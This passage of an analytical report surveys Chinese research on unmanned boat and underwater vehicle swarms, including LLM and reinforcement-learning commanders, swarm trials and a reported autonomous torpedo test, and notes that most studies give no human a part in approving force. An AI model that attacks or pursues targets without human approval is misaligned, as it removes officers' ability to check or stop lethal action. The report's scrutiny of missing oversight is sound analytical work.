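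In "bottom-up" planning, each vehicle plans its own part using its sensors and its neighbours' messages. In one method, the vehicles bid for targets, as in an auction. In another, each aircraft takes account of the positions of enemy radars and its neighbours to avoid detection and collision. Bottom-up planning makes good use of the onboard computers, but no vehicle has a full picture of the operation, and their plans can clash. Yan and Guan conclude that nobody has yet found a good way to combine the vehicles' local intelligence with the shore centre's overall view.

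The planner at the centre may be a person or software, so central control is not necessarily human control. In one top-down method that Yan and Guan describe for boats and aircraft, the upper layer is a search algorithm. A shore centre could contain an officer who approves each plan, or only a server. In *Design of Command and Control Architecture for Unmanned Vehicle Cluster*, Hu proposes moving a boat swarm's command centre to computers nearer the battlefield so that it can process information and react faster. Hu's abstract does not state whether the human commanders would move with it.

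### One order, from shore to boat

This invented example uses the kinds of method that Yan and Guan review. An officer ashore orders five boats to travel to a bay in formation, spread out across it and follow any fast vessel that enters.

The shore computer first turns the order into tasks, one patrol sector per boat, and looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

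Here cᵢⱼ is the penalty for giving task j to boat i, such as travel time, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the boat gets the task and 0 otherwise. Every task must go to exactly one boat. The result is a map with five sectors, which the officer can check before releasing the boats.

On the way to the bay, each boat computes its own steering. A simplified version of the formation controllers in the literature is

uᵢ = k Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [(pⱼ − dⱼ) − (pᵢ − dᵢ)] + k bᵢ (X − pᵢ)

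where uᵢ is the steering command for boat i, pᵢ is its position, dᵢ is its place relative to the leader, and k sets how sharply it responds. The term aᵢⱼ is 1 if boat i receives boat j's position, and otherwise 0. The sum therefore moves each boat towards its proper place among its neighbours. The last term steers towards the destination X, but only for the leader, because bᵢ is zero for all the others. Yan and Guan print an underwater version with further terms, including one for acoustic delay.

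The officer's order enters this equation only as X, or as a new set of places d if the order changes the formation. The followers never receive the destination. They keep station on other boats, in a chain that leads back to the leader. If the leader loses contact with the shore, the whole group carries on towards the old destination, even if the radios on the other four boats still work. To let the officer stop every boat, a designer has to add a stop command that reaches each one directly.

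Suppose two fast vessels now enter the bay and boats A and B are free to follow them. Boat A could reach the northern vessel in 2 minutes and the southern one in 3, while boat B would need 3 and 10. If the boat that can reach a vessel soonest claims it, A goes north and B spends 10 minutes going south. A control centre that has all four times can send A south and B north, so that both vessels have a boat alongside after 3 minutes. But if the boats have to wait more than 7 minutes for the centre's plan, they would have reached both vessels sooner with their own. The boats could also find the better plan themselves through repeated bidding, but this takes more messages, and if some are lost, both boats may chase the same vessel.

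By this stage the officer's phrase "any fast vessel" has become a speed threshold in the software, perhaps 25 knots. A rescue boat hurrying to an accident would also meet it. Unless somebody ashore looks at the contact, the choice of whom to follow rests on the officer's judgment from before the boats left. Similarly, CCTV did not explain in its account of the L30 exercise why the vessel counted as an intruder.

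Learning methods can partly join the two directions of planning. *A Review of Research on Path Planning of Unmanned Surface Vessel Swarm* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares centralised and distributed decisions in swarms that use reinforcement learning to learn their routes by trial and error in simulation. Some designs train the boats centrally, with information about the whole scene, and then let each boat act on what it can observe itself. The boats keep some of what they learned from that wider information, but they learned it in simulated situations, which may differ from those they meet at sea.

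### What the software is trying to achieve

An algorithm needs a quantity to maximise or minimise, and the choice of quantity shows what its designers are after. In one problem that Yan and Guan present, an aircraft, a boat and an AUV look for an underwater target. The software minimises the search time, within limits on the vehicles' detection ranges and on their distances from the target and from each other. Another result they summarise gives the best arrangement for a boat and an AUV that search together. The two should move in straight, parallel lines, with as little overlap between their search areas as possible, and at a relative angle α for which

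sin α = h / D

where h is the target's depth and D the straight-line distance between the two vehicles. With the target 300 metres down and the vehicles 600 metres apart, the angle is 30 or 150 degrees. Leaving such a calculation to software costs nobody any meaningful control.

Pursuit is a more serious task to delegate. *Stage-induced learning-based cooperative target hunting strategy for multiple unmanned surface vehicles* describes simulated boats that learn to surround a target that tries intelligently to escape. The study assumes from the start that the target is a vessel the boats should surround. A capture counts when the distances and angles between the boats and the target meet set conditions. Training progresses from easier to harder stages of the hunt and discourages "lazy" boats that leave the chase to the others. The reported success rate is 24.4 per cent higher than that of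 the same learning method without these additions.

Liu and Peng (2024), in *Proximal Policy Optimization-based Mission Planning Method for Surface Unmanned Boat Clusters*, apply reinforcement learning to an attack. They work at the Naval University of Engineering, and their simulated swarm strikes targets inside an enemy harbour. They treat the mission as a Markov decision process, in which the software repeatedly observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the usual form of such a process, it learns the behaviour that maximises

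E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

the expected sum of the rewards rₜ, with a factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Liu and Peng report that their boats coordinated their strikes effectively. Their abstract mentions no operator. It would be easy to put one into such a model by adding a yes-or-no entry for approval to the state and making the attack unavailable until the entry is "yes". Without that entry, nothing in the training teaches the boats to wait for anyone.

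### The maritime commander agent

*A decision architecture for unmanned surface vessel swarms using large language models* (Yang, Qiao and Song, 2025) describes a system that puts a large language model in the commander's place. The system, called the "maritime commander agent", is intended to improve a boat swarm's collaborative combat and autonomous control. It uses Qwen2.5-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024 with downloadable weights. The team did not train the model further for the task and relied on carefully written instructions, or prompts.

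Three software modules work in sequence. The perception module uses YOLOv8l, an image-recognition program, to detect and locate vessels. The second module uses fixed prompt templates to turn those detections into a plain-language description of the scene, perhaps "one vessel 800 metres north-east of boat 2, heading south at 12 knots". The decision module then uses the language model to reason about the description, calls external tools for calculations, and generates commands for the boats.

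Language models are too slow to hold a boat on course, so the team left the fine control to a much older technique, the PID controller. In its standard form it computes

u = Kₚ e + Kᵢ ∫ e dt + K_d (de/dt)

where e is the error, for example the difference between the ordered and the actual heading, and u is the correction to the rudder or engine. The three terms respond to the present error, to the error that has built up over time and to the speed at which the error is changing. A PID controller can repeat this many times a second while the language model is still working on its next command.

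Yang and colleagues claim low delay in their abstract but give no response time. *Autonomous cooperation of USV swarms via large-small language model collaboration* (Liu, Wu and Zhang, 2025) provides a rough comparison. In this system, three small language models propose actions in parallel and a larger one checks them. This cut the delay per step from 3.45 to 1.53 seconds, with a success rate of 98.8 per cent at avoiding moving obstacles. A boat doing 35 knots covers about 62 metres in the longer time and 28 in the shorter. Such delays matter for avoiding a collision but hardly for deciding which vessel to surround, so the need for speed is not a good reason to leave a person out of that decision.

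In simulation, the commander agent did much better than a traditional method with fixed rules. The success rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent when four boats tried to enclose one, and from 25 to 75 per cent in contests between ten red and ten blue boats. The fixed rules were a weak comparison, since they failed in at least three-quarters of the attempts. A test against boats trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the hunting study, would show more clearly what the language model adds.

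The abstract also omits the number of simulated runs, which greatly affects how strong the evidence is. All four percentages are consistent with 20 runs of each kind. Sixteen successes in 20 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 per cent, which is wide but still far above the old method's 20 per cent. But the figures for four boats against one are also consistent with only five runs of each kind, with one success for the rules and four for the language model, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

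The descriptions of the scene were correct 93.5 per cent of the time, so about one in 15 was wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of ten correct descriptions in a row would be about 51 per cent. Some mistakes would be harmless and the next description might correct others, but describing a friendly boat as hostile could be a disaster. An advantage of plain language is that an officer could check the description against the camera picture before the decision module acts on it.

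The abstract describes no step at which a person approves a command. It also does not specify how the boats communicate or where the language model runs, which would largely determine how a person could intervene. The model has 72 billion parameters and needs about 144 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. That is a lot for a small boat, although compression can reduce it to roughly a quarter. If the model runs ashore or on a mothership, every command has to cross a radio link, and an officer could hold it before it is sent. If each boat carries its own copy, the commands never leave the boat, and the officer would need a separate way to stop them.

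### Language models that take orders from a person

Other studies of language models and boats do give a person a role, usually at the start. In *A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage*, a person gives the swarm orders in everyday language. The model breaks a long task into smaller ones, plans routes that do not conflict, and changes the plan when something unexpected happens. In simulated patrols around a group of islands, the average success rate on complex tasks was over 80 per cent, and the boats handled more than 70 per cent of unexpected events. A supervisor would be most useful for the events the boats failed to handle, which may have been up to 30 per cent of the total.

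*Adaptive path planning for unmanned surface vehicle swarms* describes a system in which a language model selects and combines standard route-finding algorithms, and the user can guide successive revisions of the plan. The model chose suitable tools 89.7 per cent of the time, and the revisions shortened the total route by 14.55 per cent.

*Cooperative collision avoidance decision-making for intelligent ships in intersection waters* comes closest to combining top-down and bottom-up planning. One language model acts as coordinator, gathering information from all the ships and deciding which passes first, based on the navigation rules and the severity of the conflict. Each ship also has its own language model, which takes the coordinator's instruction into account and chooses how to avoid the others. In simulated encounters of two, three and four ships, the ships stayed more than two ship lengths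 apart and kept enough speed to steer. Further modules are meant to limit "hallucination", the tendency of language models to state false things with confidence. This is a much easier problem than a battle, because it involves at most four ships and they share the goal of avoiding collisions.

The table sets the simulated tasks beside the part that each study's abstract gives to a person.

| Study | Simulated task | Person's part in the abstract |
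|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Enclose one boat; fight ten against ten | None mentioned |
| Liu and colleagues | Avoid moving obstacles | None mentioned |
| Liu and Peng | Strike targets in a harbour | None mentioned |
| *Stage-induced learning-based cooperative target hunting strategy for multiple unmanned surface vehicles* | Surround an escaping boat | None mentioned |
| *A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage* | Patrol around islands | Gives orders in everyday language |
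| *Adaptive path planning for unmanned surface vehicle swarms* | Plan routes past obstacles | Guides revisions of the plan |
| *Cooperative collision avoidance decision-making for intelligent ships in intersection waters* | Pass safely where waterways meet | None mentioned |

In the two studies that mention a person, the person sets or revises a task. None of the abstracts mentions a person approving the use of force, even though the fighting and strike tasks would call for such approval.

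### How often operators appear in the reviews

The review *Cooperative control and game-theoretic methods of multiple unmanned surface vehicles* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers game theory as well as conventional control methods. In a non-cooperative game, each player pursues its own goal. The players may be opponents, or boats of the same swarm that compete for the best position. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Huang and colleagues see these games as a way to reconcile the aims of individual boats with those of the group. Their abstract does not mention a human operator, who could in principle be another player with the power to veto a move.

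Diao and Cao (2026), in *Unmanned surface vehicle swarm formation control technology*, list limited autonomous decision-making as one of the main obstacles. They expect reinforcement learning and distributed decisions to move boat swarms from "fixed formations" to "adaptive cooperation". They have peaceful uses in mind, such as marine exploration and emergency response, so interest in more autonomy extends beyond weapons research.

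Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous formation control technology for unmanned marine vehicles*, describe formations of different kinds of vehicle as a key way of fighting together in future battles at sea. Besides the joint design of communication and control, they recommend research on control that learns from data, common standards that let different vehicles work together, and fault-tolerant control. None of these concerns operators directly, though common standards might make it easier for one control station to command several kinds of vehicle. They also track American practice closely, and include a table of US Navy exercises that starts in April 2021 with a first attempt at a shared command structure for air, surface and underwater vehicles. Unmanned vehicles carried out combined strikes in May 2023, and boats were tested for autonomy on long missions that August. The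 last entry, from March 2024, is a test under combat-like conditions meant to expose technical faults and speed up deployment.

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Research Progress on AI-Driven Decision and Control of Maritime Unmanned Systems*, include "human-machine collaboration" in a list of future solutions. They also identify AI models' lack of interpretability as a problem, which bears directly on supervision. An officer who cannot find out why the software proposes a manoeuvre has to rely on trust or instinct to approve or reject it, so the officer's decision is a weak check on the software.

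Of the five reviews by Hou, Huang, Diao, Li, Deng and their co-authors, only Deng's mentions people in its abstract. The full texts may well discuss operators, but operators are evidently not a main theme.

Of Yan and Guan's five practical scenarios, only deep-sea mining has an operator, who remotely controls several mining vehicles on the seabed from the shore. The scenarios for hunting submarines and landing on an island have none. Yan and Guan list human-in-the-loop control as one of seven directions for future work because, they say, full autonomy cannot complete a swarm's tasks efficiently and stably in complicated seas and on certain important occasions. They give the example of a robot arm whose operator adjusts its position by camera and its grip by feel, but add that such methods cannot be transferred directly to maritime swarms because communication at sea is too poor. Their argument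 is about performance, so unlike an argument from legal or moral responsibility for an attack, it would lose its force if the software became good enough.

People are central to a separate branch of research, on crewed and uncrewed vessels that operate together. *Research on collaborative control of manned/unmanned boats on the surface*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) at Harbin Engineering University and PLA Unit 92942, divides the work between crewed and uncrewed ships at each stage of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. It applies this division to reconnaissance and to a joint attack. The abstract mentions a specific allocation of tasks but does not state whether the crewed ship has to approve each shot.

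### Trials on the water

Universities have reported far fewer trials of surface swarms on the water than simulations. Yan and Guan list three Chinese sea trials that spanned air and water. In June 2018 the Shenyang Institute of Automation ran what they call the country's first joint air-sea observation trial, off Dalian. In September 2020 a team led by the oceanographer Chen Dake at a marine laboratory in southern China tested a system of air, surface and underwater vehicles off Zhuhai. In May 2022 Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested *Nezha IV*, which can both fly and travel under water, off an island in Hainan.

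*Nezha IV* is a single vehicle, so its trial provides no evidence about swarms. For the other two trials, Yan and Guan do not report the number of boats, the communication links, the operators' role or any measured results. Those trials show that Chinese institutes have operated mixed groups at sea, but not how the groups made decisions.

*Advances and frontiers of key technologies in intelligent navigation* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on autonomous voyages of 100 and 1,000 kilometres by unmanned vessels. These voyages are substantial tests of whether a vessel can perceive its surroundings, plan a route and follow it, but they do not test whether several vessels can divide a task among themselves or resolve conflicting task assignments.

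Trials are scarce partly because tests at sea are costly, risky and difficult to run for long, according to Yan and Guan. They recommend simulations that include some real equipment, along with "digital twins", detailed virtual copies of the vehicles and their surroundings. But they also note that the route-planning methods they discuss often treat a boat as a single point, without length or momentum, and that most ignore communication quality. According to *Autonomous unmanned surface vehicle docking using large language model guide reinforcement learning*, behaviour learnt in simulation often fails to transfer to the real world. An 80 per cent success rate in a simulated encirclement therefore does not show how often the same boats would succeed in two-metre waves with half their messages lost.

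### What a missing operator means

Most of these papers are about how boats should move once they have a task. Who gave the task or who may cancel it makes no difference to that problem, so researchers leave out the operator, just as they leave out a boat's length when they model it as a point. Leaving the operator out of a paper does not imply that the navy will do without one.

Including people in training is also awkward. Reinforcement learning may need a hundred thousand practice runs, and if an officer spent ten seconds on a decision in each, the training would take more than eleven days nonstop. A research group would naturally train the boats first and add the officer later, if at all. Some researchers work on both autonomy and cooperation with crews. Feng Weiqiang of PLA Unit 92942 co-wrote both Lou and colleagues' review of autonomous navigation and Wang and colleagues' paper on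 sharing tasks with crewed ships, so a reader of the review alone could badly misjudge how his unit thinks about crews.

The studies mainly show what researchers want the software to be able to do. Several researchers openly say they want boats that can pursue, surround or attack an opponent without detailed instructions. They measure success by speed, captures and victories. None of the abstracts reports how often the boats chased or struck the wrong vessel, although a supervisor would need that number before trusting the boats. The researchers may have assumed that someone else would identify the targets, or may not have considered the question.

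Adding a person after training would also change the results, because the boats have learnt to act at once rather than wait for approval. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve an encirclement, a target moving at 20 knots travels about 100 metres in that time, and the boats may need new positions. The supervised swarm's success rate could be lower than the published one, which would tempt a navy to drop the approval. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the same pursuit with delays of, for example, ten seconds and one minute, but none of the abstracts reports such a test.

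## Tests of underwater groups in pools, lakes and the sea

Underwater groups are harder to operate than boat swarms because the vehicles can exchange few messages and nobody ashore can watch them. Chinese institutes have nevertheless tested groups of real vehicles in a swimming pool and in the open sea. The pool test used the most vehicles and had independent witnesses. Most of the sea trials were for oceanography. The report most relevant to the use of force describes a vehicle that fired at a dummy submarine in 2010, but its details are second-hand and hard to check.

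### The pool record of August 2026

On the evening of 29 August 2026, 116 small, light AUVs travelled together under water in an outdoor swimming pool at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Guinness World Records accepted the run as a record for the most autonomous underwater vehicles travelling at the same time. The university shares the record with a subsidiary of Xi'an Tianhe Defence Technology, which developed and makes the vehicle, called the TH-618.

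Ma (2026) reports in *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* that the vehicles covered more than 500 metres between 17:56:02 and 18:30:22, an average of about 0.24 metres per second, or roughly a quarter of a slow walking pace. If the pool is 50 metres long, the group had to travel at least ten lengths and turn or circle repeatedly, which is harder for a formation than a straight run. In a 50 by 25 metre pool, 116 vehicles spread evenly at one depth would be a little over 3 metres apart.

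A Guinness adjudicator and two professors, one from Xi'an Jiaotong University and one from Xidian University, watched the whole run, so the number of vehicles is much better attested than Yunzhou's 56 boats. The witnesses were certifying a count, a distance and a time, and did not need to establish how the vehicles coordinated. Guinness accepted 116 vehicles as valid, but Ma does not give the number that started, so the failure rate is unknown.

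The largest foreign group of small vehicles in Yu and colleagues' 2024 table of trials is the 41 that an Austrian laboratory tested under water in 2015. The Xi'an record involved far more vehicles. Ma also presents it as a breakthrough in 实战, which usually means actual combat, and Hively (2026), in *A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash With A Drone Swarm*, considers it "much more than a gimmick". Whether it deserves these descriptions depends on how the vehicles stayed together and how much of that would work outside a pool.

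### Keeping station by sight

Ma reports that the vehicles held formation on their own using real-time vision, but does not explain the method. The general technique is well understood and works without messages between vehicles.

Each vehicle first has to find a neighbour in its camera picture. Designers can make this easier by fitting lights or painting a pattern of known size on the hull. The neighbour's place in the picture gives its direction. If it appears u pixels from the centre, and the camera's focal length is f, also in pixels, the angle is

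θ = arctan(u / f)

The neighbour's apparent size gives its distance:

Z = f × W / w

where W is its true width and w its width in the picture. Take a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels and a neighbour 20 centimetres wide. At 2 metres the neighbour is 80 pixels wide in the picture, and at 8 metres only 20. If the software misjudges the width by one pixel, the distance is wrong by about 2.5 centimetres in the first case and about 40 in the second. A vehicle does best to steer by the neighbours closest to it.

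The software then compares the neighbour's position with where it should be. The formation controller described earlier for boats depends only on the difference between two positions, pⱼ − pᵢ. A boat can calculate that difference from its own satellite fix and one its neighbour sends by radio. A camera measures the difference directly, so neither vehicle has to know where it is or transmit anything. The vehicle still needs a compass to convert "ahead and to the left" into a fixed direction. It speeds up, slows down or turns to reduce the error in the neighbour's relative position, then takes another picture and repeats the process several times a second.

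*Advance into Ocean*, a review from Tsinghua University (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), describes two sets of rules that could use such measurements. In the leader-follower method, each follower steers by its leader's bearing and distance. *Research Status and Development Trends of Deep-sea Unmanned Equipment Control System* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the two most common ways to keep underwater vehicles in formation, along with the virtual structure, which works much like the "virtual leader" of Yunzhou's gala boats. The Tsinghua review's other method is flocking, based on three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987. A vehicle moves away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches its neighbours' heading and speed (alignment), and moves towards the middle of those it can see (cohesion). Flocking needs no leader, but it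 does not produce a fixed shape. Ma describes a formation that held its shape, so the vehicles probably used something closer to the leader-follower method.

A follower that steers by sight can react only after its neighbour has visibly moved. If each vehicle takes half a second to respond, the tenth follower in a chain turns five seconds after the leader. At the record's average speed, the leader has moved 1.2 metres by then, which is manageable. At 2 metres per second it would have moved 10 metres, and the last vehicles might have lost sight of the ones ahead. Small corrections can also grow as they pass down the line, much as one driver's light braking can stop traffic further back. A vehicle that watches several neighbours at once is less affected by this.

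Somebody also has to decide where the formation goes. In a pool, a stored route for the leading vehicles would be enough. Ma does not report who planned the route, how many people ran the test or whether they could stop the vehicles with a signal. A stop signal matters little in a pool, because the vehicles cannot leave it and people can lift them out.

### Why open water is harder

Ma lists the difficulties of working under water as the lack of radio and satellite navigation, high pressure, low visibility and limited sensing. A clean swimming pool in daylight has neither high pressure nor low visibility, and visibility matters most for a group that steers by camera. The fraction of light that crosses a distance z of water without being absorbed or scattered is

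e^(−cz)

where c depends on the water. Usual textbook values are about 0.15 per metre for clear ocean, 0.4 for coastal water and 2.2 for a muddy harbour. Over 3 metres, about 64 per cent of the light gets through in clear ocean, 30 per cent near the coast and only 0.1 per cent in the harbour. Filtered pool water is about as clear as the open ocean. In the harbour, vehicles would need to be within about a metre of each other to see anything, and at that distance a gust of current could push them together.

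Daylight also helped, since the run ended well before sunset. In deep water or at night, the vehicles would need lamps, which use energy, fog the picture by lighting up particles in the water, and could reveal the group to an enemy.

Chen and colleagues warn that irregular turbulence affects vehicles' navigation, energy use and control, and sometimes their safety. Even a smooth current of half a knot (0.26 metres per second) would cancel the average speed of the pool run. Because the current would carry every vehicle along equally, the group could drift out of its assigned area while keeping its formation, and a vehicle that tracked only its neighbours would not detect the drift. In a pool, the walls and floor markings can serve as fixed points, but at sea the bottom is usually too far away to see.

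Keeping formation is also a much simpler problem than choosing a target, and there was no target in the Xi'an pool. The camera software has to recognise only another TH-618, whose size and appearance its designers know exactly. A target is unfamiliar, and its crew may be trying to hide or disguise it. Beyond a few metres the vehicles would also have to use sonar, and Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet developed a mature theory for recognising objects in sonar images. This was still a problem in 2026, when Xu, Yin and colleagues wrote in *Forward-looking-sonar-based recognition and tracking method for small targets in UUV formation operations* that UUVs were not good enough at continuously recognising and tracking a small target as they approached it from a distance. One of them also works at the 710th Research Institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC.

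### Groups at sea

In a 2021 review, Chen and colleagues concluded that Chinese work on underwater swarm intelligence was still mainly theory and simulation. But Yu and colleagues' table includes several Chinese vehicle groups that were tested at sea, at least some before that review came out.

| Organisation | Vehicles | Date | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Ship Scientific Research Center | *Haixiang* gliders, in a project with a five-vehicle detection scheme | 2016 | Travelled as a networked formation and measured the sea |
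| Tianjin University | *Petrel* gliders, number not given | August 2017 | Completed a stage of a network for observing ocean eddies |
| Shenyang Institute of Automation | Several *Explorer 100* AUVs | 2019–2020 | Observed features of the ocean while linked by sound |
| Shenyang Institute of Automation | Eight *Sea Wing* gliders | 2021 | Observed the western Pacific as a group |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Three *Yongyi* AUVs | July 2021 | Switched quickly between a triangle and a line |
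| Zhejiang University | 54 vehicles of three kinds | 2017–2021 | Studied eddies and underwater sound, and detected targets |

Yu and colleagues do not give the spacing, mission length or time between surfacings for any of these groups. Their figure of 54 is the size of the network Zhejiang University built, and may not be the number of vehicles in the water on any one day.

The three *Yongyi* vehicles came from the university that set the pool record. Yu and colleagues place them in a programme for finding underwater targets in shallow coastal waters, which includes research on autonomous target tracking and on detection by several vehicles. That purpose makes their trial more relevant to military use than the pool test of 116 vehicles, although changing from a triangle to a line again tested formation-keeping. Yu and colleagues do not report that the vehicles found or tracked anything during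 the 2021 trial.

Half of the groups in the table consist partly or entirely of gliders. A glider moves without needing a propeller. It pumps oil into or out of an external bladder, which changes its volume and makes it rise or sink, and its wings turn part of that movement into forward motion. It follows a long zigzag between the surface and the depths and uses very little energy. *Leviathan Wakes*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the *Sea Wing* line to the state shipbuilder, while the Chinese review by Yu and colleagues attributes it to the Shenyang Institute. The review is probably more reliable here, because it links the glider to specific voyages.

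A glider normally contacts people when it surfaces. It fixes its position by satellite, sends its measurements and collects new orders. A glider that dives to 1,000 metres and back at a vertical speed of 0.15 metres per second, while moving forward at 0.3 metres per second, surfaces every 3 hours and 42 minutes, about 4 kilometres further on. These are typical values, not those of a particular Chinese mission. People ashore can change the glider's next destination, its diving depth or the sensors it uses only during these contacts.

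When eight such gliders surface at evenly staggered times, one of them reports to shore about every 28 minutes, but a new order takes up to 3 hours and 42 minutes to reach all eight. This delay matters little for studying an ocean eddy, which can be 100 kilometres across and last for weeks. An oceanographer can use the morning's data to see where the eddy is moving and send the gliders after it. The delay would matter more for tracking a ship, which could be more than 100 kilometres away by the time the last glider received its order.

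Gliders in such a fleet can work together without exchanging messages, because people or software ashore can coordinate them. Tianjin University planned its gliders' movements with artificial potential fields, the method of simulated pushes and pulls. Yu and colleagues do not specify where that calculation ran, but a computer ashore is the natural place because it has plenty of power and receives every glider's position. The AUVs in the *Explorer 100* group, by contrast, communicated with one another by sound, so they could have adjusted to each other without surfacing. Wang and colleagues describe the kind of software most such AUVs use. A top layer holds the mission and breaks it into tasks, a middle layer carries out the tasks, and a bottom layer runs the motors and sensors. An operator's new order replaces part of what the top layer holds, and the software then determines how to carry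 it out.

The Shenyang Institute's air-and-sea trial off Dalian in June 2018 is difficult to compare with these because Yan and Guan do not report its size, duration or results. Yu and colleagues include two later groups from the same institute in their table but omit this trial, possibly because their subject is underwater networks and the trial had few submerged vehicles or none. If so, the operators could have used radio throughout and would not have faced the main difficulty of an underwater group.

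The ROS-DESERT sea trial described earlier, in which vehicles moved to restore contact, is still the best recent evidence of how submerged vehicles deal with a broken link. DESERT began at the University of Padua, so the trial helps explain the technique but is not evidence of Chinese progress. It also shows that more onboard autonomy can sometimes increase human control.

### The reported test of 2010

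None of these groups is reported to have attacked anything. For an example of an attack, analysts usually cite Chen's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*, a July 2021 South China Morning Post story about a single vehicle. According to Chen, the military had funded the project, and a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues in the *Journal of Harbin Engineering University* had just partly declassified it.

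In the newspaper's account, Liang's team put one UUV into the water off Fujian province in 2010, in or near the Taiwan Strait. They programmed it to follow a set route about 10 metres below the surface, and elsewhere they placed a mock submarine that imitated the noise of a real one. When the UUV's sonar picked up the sound, it switched to a combat mode. It circled in a hexagonal pattern and pointed its sonar at different sources of noise while software tried to identify the target. Then it fired one torpedo, which carried no charge, and hit the mock submarine. Liang and colleagues reportedly described this as China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine in open water with no people involved.

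This account is second-hand. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* reports that David Hambling, writing for Forbes, found no such paper listed on the journal's website that month. The War Zone adds that a formerly classified paper might not appear there, and that it is unclear where the newspaper got its copy. Without the original wording, several important points remain uncertain. "Without human instruction" could describe the whole run or only the part after the UUV detected the sound of the target. The engineers may have had a way to abort the attack. They may also have made several attempts and reported only the successful one.

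Hambling doubted that a university would handle a torpedo in an early test and suggested that the team had only simulated the launch. The university's civilian status is a fairly weak reason for doubt, because Harbin Engineering University began in 1953 as a PLA institute and still has close ties to the military, as The War Zone points out. A better reason for caution is that the newspaper has run stories about extraordinary Chinese weapons that never appeared. The original paper, if genuine, may not be neutral either. Kirchberger (2023), in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, warns that disinformation about progress in advanced arms is a routine tool of information warfare, but also finds many useful hints in open Chinese sources, including job advertisements on university websites.

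The basic sequence is believable, because naval mines that detect a submarine by its sound and release a homing torpedo existed before this test. The American Hammerhead mine that The War Zone mentions is a newer example. A moving vehicle that did the same in 2010 would have been an advance, but not an astonishing one. The claim that the UUV could identify the target's origin is much more doubtful. The engineers placed only one object in the test that sounded like a submarine. To show that the software could tell an enemy from a friend, they would have needed at least a second mock craft that the UUV was supposed to leave alone, and the newspaper mentions none.

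People made the main decision before the launch, when they chose a route and an area where anything that sounded like a submarine was a legitimate target. That rule is harmless in a test, but in a war in the Taiwan Strait it could also make a target of a Chinese submarine or one from a neutral country. Liang reportedly wrote that every subsystem of an uncrewed submarine, from those that gather information to those that assess the target, must be able to make decisions entirely on its own. On a crewed submarine, according to the newspaper, sonar operators judge whether a vessel is friendly and the captain makes the final decision.

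DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021) presented this in its headline as a finished weapon. But Warrior Maven's *China's Navy Could Soon Have a New Weapon to Kill Navy Submarines* summarises an earlier report in the same Hong Kong newspaper, which said that planned large robotic submarines would not, at least for the time being, make attack decisions entirely on their own, and that an officer would have to approve each attack. The two reports can both be right, since engineers may test whether a vehicle can attack alone while the navy intends to require approval.

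The newspaper's account is not entirely consistent about whether the vehicles can work in groups. According to the newspaper, Liang and colleagues think the vehicles mostly work individually now but could patrol in packs after technical upgrades. Later, the newspaper reports that Liang wrote that the vehicles already have the sonar, AI and communications to coordinate as a fleet and attack one target from several positions at once. The second passage may describe the purpose of the upgrades rather than something the team had done. Either way, the 2010 test involved one vehicle, and the newspaper reports no test of a group attack.

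### Sensing as a group with few messages

Several vehicles that share the right information can locate a target that one vehicle cannot. *Underwater Cooperative Target Tracking Using Maritime Cross-Domain Swarms* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into locating the group's own vehicles, tracking the target, communicating, and planning where to go next. It recommends designing these functions together because each depends on the others.

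The simplest way to divide a search is to give each AUV its own strip of seabed, which people can assign before launch. The vehicles then need to communicate only if one of them finds something or breaks down and leaves a gap. An AUV that covers a strip 200 metres wide at 2 metres per second searches 1.44 square kilometres an hour, so ten AUVs in neighbouring strips search 14.4.

Tracking a moving submarine takes more coordination. A vehicle that only listens can tell the direction of a sound but not how far away its source is. Two vehicles can combine their directions. Let b be the distance between them, and let α and β be the angles by which their lines of sight lean inwards from straight ahead. The target's distance in front of them is

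y = b / (tan α + tan β)

If two vehicles 2 kilometres apart each measure the direction to a target 5 kilometres ahead of their midpoint, with a typical error of one degree, the distance they calculate is typically wrong by about 320 metres. At 4 kilometres apart, the error falls to about 180 metres, but the vehicles need a longer acoustic link. Errors in the vehicles' own positions add to the distance error, which is why Li and colleagues include locating the vehicles in the tracking problem.

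Each vehicle needs to send only the time, its position and the bearing, perhaps 16 bytes, which takes a fraction of a second even at acoustic data rates. However, the vehicles usually have to take turns, and each must wait for the previous message to cross the whole group. If the group is 5 kilometres across, a turn lasts about 3.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. Ten vehicles need 35 seconds for one round, during which a submarine at 5 metres per second moves 175 metres. With 54 vehicles, a round takes more than three minutes and the submarine moves over 900 metres. A larger group can therefore have older information about the target, unless only a few of its vehicles transmit.

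For that reason, planning includes deciding whose measurements are worth having. Li and colleagues cover route planning based on selecting sensors and on information entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a target's position on a map, with errors that follow the usual bell curve, the entropy is

H = ½ ln[(2πe)² det Σ]

where det Σ grows with the area in which the target probably lies. The software estimates how much each possible move would reduce H and sends the vehicles where they would learn the most. A vehicle directly behind another one adds little, while one off to the side adds a lot.

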